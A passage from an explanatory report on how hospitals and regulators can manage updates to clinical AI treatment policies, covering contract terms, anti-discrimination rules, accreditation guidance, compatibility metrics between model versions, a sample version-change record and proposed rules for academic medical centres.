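Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in the purchase contract and again with every update. For a treatment policy, a hospital should ask for more:

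- notice before an update, with enough time to test it on local patients
- access to both versions during the test
- the right to refuse the update or delay it
- support for the old version for a set period after the switch

A large health system can probably get such terms, but a small hospital may have to accept the supplier's standard contract. This is the strongest reason to regret losing a rule that applied to everyone.

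### The discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, these tools can be software or paper flowcharts, and they include tools that recommend care. The regulation therefore covers a treatment policy whether or not the policy is a medical device.

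The regulation requires hospitals to make reasonable, ongoing efforts both to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Hospitals have had to comply since 1 May 2025.

These duties are still in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that concern gender identity, but the government's notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list the section on decision support tools among them. Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology reported that the department's intentions were unclear after it reorganised and removed several compliance resources from its website.

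An update can add a policy to the list of tools a hospital must examine under the regulation, or remove it. If the new version of a sepsis policy uses age as an input and the old one didn't, the hospital must now examine it. If a supplier removes race as an input, the policy may drop off the list, but it can still treat groups differently through other measurements, as the change of kidney equation showed. Comparing the changed recommendations by group is a better safeguard than checking the policy's inputs, and it also gives the hospital evidence that it made a reasonable effort.

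### Accreditation guidance

The Joint Commission (2025), which accredits most American hospitals, announced a partnership with the nonprofit Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in June 2025, and the two published guidance that September. Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025) lists seven elements in the guidance: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, ongoing quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training.

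The Joint Commission and CHAI call for hospital policies on local validation and monitoring, which is the part of their guidance that is useful for a version change. 24x7's *Joint Commission, CHAI Release Initial Guidance* describes these as high-level recommendations, and they are not binding. CHAI's members include technology companies, so some of the organisations behind the guidance sell software to the hospitals that follow it.

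Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) reported that a voluntary certification followed in June 2026. It assesses whether an organisation governs its AI well. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, it doesn't certify individual products or assess whether a particular use is appropriate. CHAI published playbooks alongside it on topics such as oversight committees, managing software over its lifetime and supervising suppliers.

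A certified hospital therefore has a process for reviewing updates, which helps when a supplier announces one. But certification does not show whether version 4 of a sepsis policy is better than version 3.

### When a better version leads to worse care

Clinicians who use a tool for months learn where it goes wrong. An update can make that knowledge out of date.

Suppose a policy gives good advice in 90 of 100 cases, and experienced doctors recognise the other ten and overrule it, so all 100 patients get good treatment. A new version gives good advice in 95 cases, but its five errors are in cases the old version got right. Doctors have learned to trust the policy in those cases, so they follow the bad advice. Only 95 patients now get good treatment, even though the new version is more accurate.

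Ötles and colleagues describe two ways to measure how much of an old prediction model's correct behaviour survives an update. The existing measure, *backwards trust compatibility*, counts patients:

patients both versions classify correctly / patients the old version classifies correctly

If good advice counts as a correct classification, the score in the example above is 85/90, or 0.94. The score depends on each version's threshold. Ötles and colleagues describe two models that rank every patient perfectly, yet the score can be 0.5, 0.75 or 1 depending on the new version's threshold.

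Their own measure, *rank-based compatibility*, avoids thresholds by counting pairs of patients in which one had the outcome, such as death, and the other did not. A model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the higher risk to the patient who had the outcome.

pairs both versions rank correctly / pairs the old version ranks correctly

In one illustration, 11 patients make 30 pairs. The old model ranks 26 pairs correctly and the new one ranks 28. The new model corrects three of the old model's errors but gets one pair wrong that the old model had right. It therefore keeps 25 of the old model's 26 correct rankings, for a score of 25/26, or 0.96.

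Accuracy alone puts a floor under this score. The new model gets only two pairs wrong, so at worst it loses two of the old model's 26, which gives 24/26, or 0.92. In general, when the new model is at least as accurate as the old one and both are better than chance, the lowest possible score is

(old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) / old AUROC

An old and a new model could both have an AUROC of 0.75 and a score as low as 0.67, which would mean that the new model misranks a third of the pairs the old one ranked correctly. Comparing their AUROCs would not reveal these new errors.

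Developers can also train for compatibility. Ötles and colleagues added a training penalty for pairs that the old model ranked correctly and the new one doesn't, and tested it on models that predict death in hospital from MIMIC-III records. Compared with ordinary ways of choosing an update, the penalty raised compatibility by 0.019 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.035) without a significant loss of AUROC. Of every 1,000 pairs the old model ranked correctly, the new model also ranked about 19 more correctly than it would have with ordinary selection.

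The gain is small, and the test was easy. Ötles and colleagues divided the records at random, so the patients in the old and new models' data didn't differ as they would after a real shift. The researchers also didn't test whether clinicians worked better with the more compatible version.

Neither measure transfers directly to a treatment policy, because the records don't contain the correct dose. Counting how often the two versions agree would treat every improvement as a disruption. A closer equivalent would use the hazardous decisions that Festor and colleagues defined for the AI Clinician, and measure how often the new version avoids a hazard that the old version avoided. The hospital could also count changes only where clinicians usually accepted the old advice, because they are least likely to notice a new error there.

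Clinicians should hear about those changes before the switch, with examples of real patients. If they read only "improved performance" in a release note, they have no reason to check any particular patient more closely.

### A version-change record

A hospital can put all of this into a short record that the approvers sign before the switch. The entries below are for an invented sepsis policy.

| Entry | Example |
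|---|---|
| Reason | Clinicians have overruled vasopressor advice more often for patients aged 65 and over since the new blood pressure target |
| Data period | Training on admissions from 2021 to 2025, testing on January to August 2026, with 90-day outcomes complete |
| Changed recommendations | 54 of 600 test patients (9%): 9 of 300 under 65 (3%) and 45 of 300 aged 65 and over (15%) |
| Approvers | Head of intensive care, lead pharmacist, senior nurse, and a statistician who did not work on the revision |
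| Stopping rule | Suspend the policy if a required input fails, a clinician reports a dangerous recommendation, or deaths cross the limit set before the switch |
| Rollback | The informatics doctor on call can restore version 3 within an hour, and staff have rehearsed it |

The entry on changed recommendations is the most likely to alter the decision. Recommendations change for 9% of patients overall, mostly older patients. This version would fail the illustrative regulatory plan in the previous section, which allows changed advice for at most 10% of patients in any group.

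The hospital should keep records of rejected versions too. If the version that passes was the sixth one tried on the same test patients, the approvers need to know, because it may have passed by chance.

After the switch, the record should also include overrides and the reasons for them. Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorisation, which decides in advance whether Medicare will pay for a treatment, shows why. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians had therefore reversed more than half of the AI's refusals, which nobody could have known from the final decisions alone.

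### Separate rules for academic medical centres?

Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues in a 2026 opinion piece that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* summarises the piece, and three experts whom RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

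The proposal follows Gottlieb's criticism of the FDA. In 2025 he argued that the agency's policy on decision support could conflict with what Congress intended (Craven, 2025, *Gottlieb*). According to AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, he also claimed that many suppliers of record systems deliberately limited their software to avoid FDA review.

The case for separate rules is strongest for revisions. An academic centre that builds a policy has the original records, the code and the clinicians who use it, and it can often detect a local shift before an outside body could. If each refit needed a device submission, the centre might keep an outdated version in use for months. Device law is also written for manufacturers that sell one product to many customers, and a hospital that retrains a model for its own wards fits that description poorly.

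The main objection is that a wrong dose does the same harm whether a hospital or a company wrote the software. A centre that builds, tests and approves its own policy also has less independent scrutiny than a company that sells one, and its researchers' careers and publications may depend on the result. Local knowledge doesn't solve the shortage of data either, because one centre treats too few patients with sepsis to run the annual survival test in the illustrative plan.

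Separate rules would be easier to defend if they required reviewers from outside the development team, a public register of versions, and a randomised comparison before a policy with a new reward or a new drug guides care. Congress would also have to decide whether a centre may share its policy with other hospitals. A ban on sharing, like the one in the EU's exemption for hospital-made devices, would limit each policy to the centre whose staff understand it. But smaller hospitals would then have to rely on commercial suppliers, whose updates they are least able to test.
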